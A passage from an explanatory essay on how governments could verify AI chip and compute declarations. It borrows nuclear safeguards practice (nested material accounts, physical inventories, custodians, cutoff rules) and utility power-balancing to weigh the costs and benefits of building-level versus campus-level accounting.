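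Nuclear plants have such a design. A 2022 guide from the NRC describes plants with separate areas for processing, for storage, and for receiving and shipping. Processing changes the material, so operators have to measure it there. The storage and shipping areas are typically item control areas. Operators take a physical inventory of the whole plant at least every nine months.

N1 could work much the same way. Its storeroom and loading bay would be item control areas, where a count is enough. The halls would need a count plus a balance of use, because the chips there are running.

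Suppose the verifier finds N1 short by 3,000 chips. The registry shows which ones are missing, and the counts at N2 and N3 show whether they were moved there. For the split run, the declaration lists both campuses, and the verifier compares each half with the records of N1 and S1. The secret run remains difficult to detect because it uses about 7 million of the region's 216 million monthly chip-hours, and the company can attribute those hours to idle time or inefficient software unless sensors show otherwise.

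Because the units are nested, the verifier can also compare an outer measurement with the sum of the inner ones. Electricity companies already find theft this way. According to Parshall, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia. The company used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a cluster of 16 H100s.

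On the North campus, the verifier could subtract the readings of the three building meters from the reading at the grid connection. A large remainder would suggest undeclared equipment elsewhere on the site. In data from the Caltech campus, Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. If that also held for a campus drawing 200 megawatts, which is far from certain, the uncertainty would be only 40 kilowatts. Parshall leaves combining grid data with meters inside declared sites to future work. This method would not reveal a secret run on declared chips, because the building readings already include their power use.

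### The costs of nesting

Every extra boundary creates transfers to record. If 3 percent of chips fail each year, this developer replaces 9,000. If it keeps each campus's spares in one building, two thirds of the replacements, or about 16 a day, cross a building boundary and need an entry in both buildings' accounts. With campus accounts alone, the company wouldn't have to report any of them. The eCFR requires the same kind of work from nuclear plants, which have to document all transfers between internal areas and reconcile the records of each area, and of the whole plant, with the physical inventory.

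Chips that move during an inventory can also be counted twice. Suppose 400 chips travel from N2 to S3 on the day of the inventory. If inspectors count N2 in the morning and S3 in the evening, they count those chips twice, and the regional total would look right even if another 400 had gone missing. The eCFR addresses this with cutoff procedures, which fix the moment after which a transfer belongs to the next period, and a rule that no item may appear on the list twice. With a central registry of serial numbers, a computer could find duplicates in seconds.

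Use is easier to count twice. Suppose a cloud customer rents chips from the developer and uses 10 million chip-hours to train a model. The developer reports those hours as rented, and the customer reports them as a training run. The reported total for the month is then 226 million chip-hours, although only 216 million were available. The agreement would need a rule that assigns rented hours to the customer, so that only the customer's declaration counts as final use.

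More accounts also require more inspectors. Nuclear safeguards cap routine inspection at each plant, and for plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium the cap is at least 1.5 person-years annually. At that rate, six building accounts would take 9 person-years a year and two campus accounts would take 3. The extra inspectors might cost $3 million a year, very little compared with roughly $9 billion worth of chips, but governments would have to find and train them. Governments would also need other inspectors to look for undeclared sites. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, searching for small clusters behind other customers' meters would take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out.

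The company also needs more staff. The NRC's guide recommends that nobody be the custodian of more than one area, because someone in charge of two could cover up a loss in one with a false transfer from the other. Six custodians for six buildings is manageable, but 7,500 custodians for 7,500 racks would be impractical, which is a good reason to treat racks as entries in a building's records instead of giving them their own accounts.

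Keeping more records seems to help cheats if nobody follows up on small discrepancies. The more records there are, the more often they will disagree for innocent reasons, and the easier it becomes to dismiss 3,000 missing chips as a clerical error. But a verifier with only a campus account sees fewer discrepancies because nobody records the moves that cause them. That verifier would have to search three buildings to find out where the chips had been.
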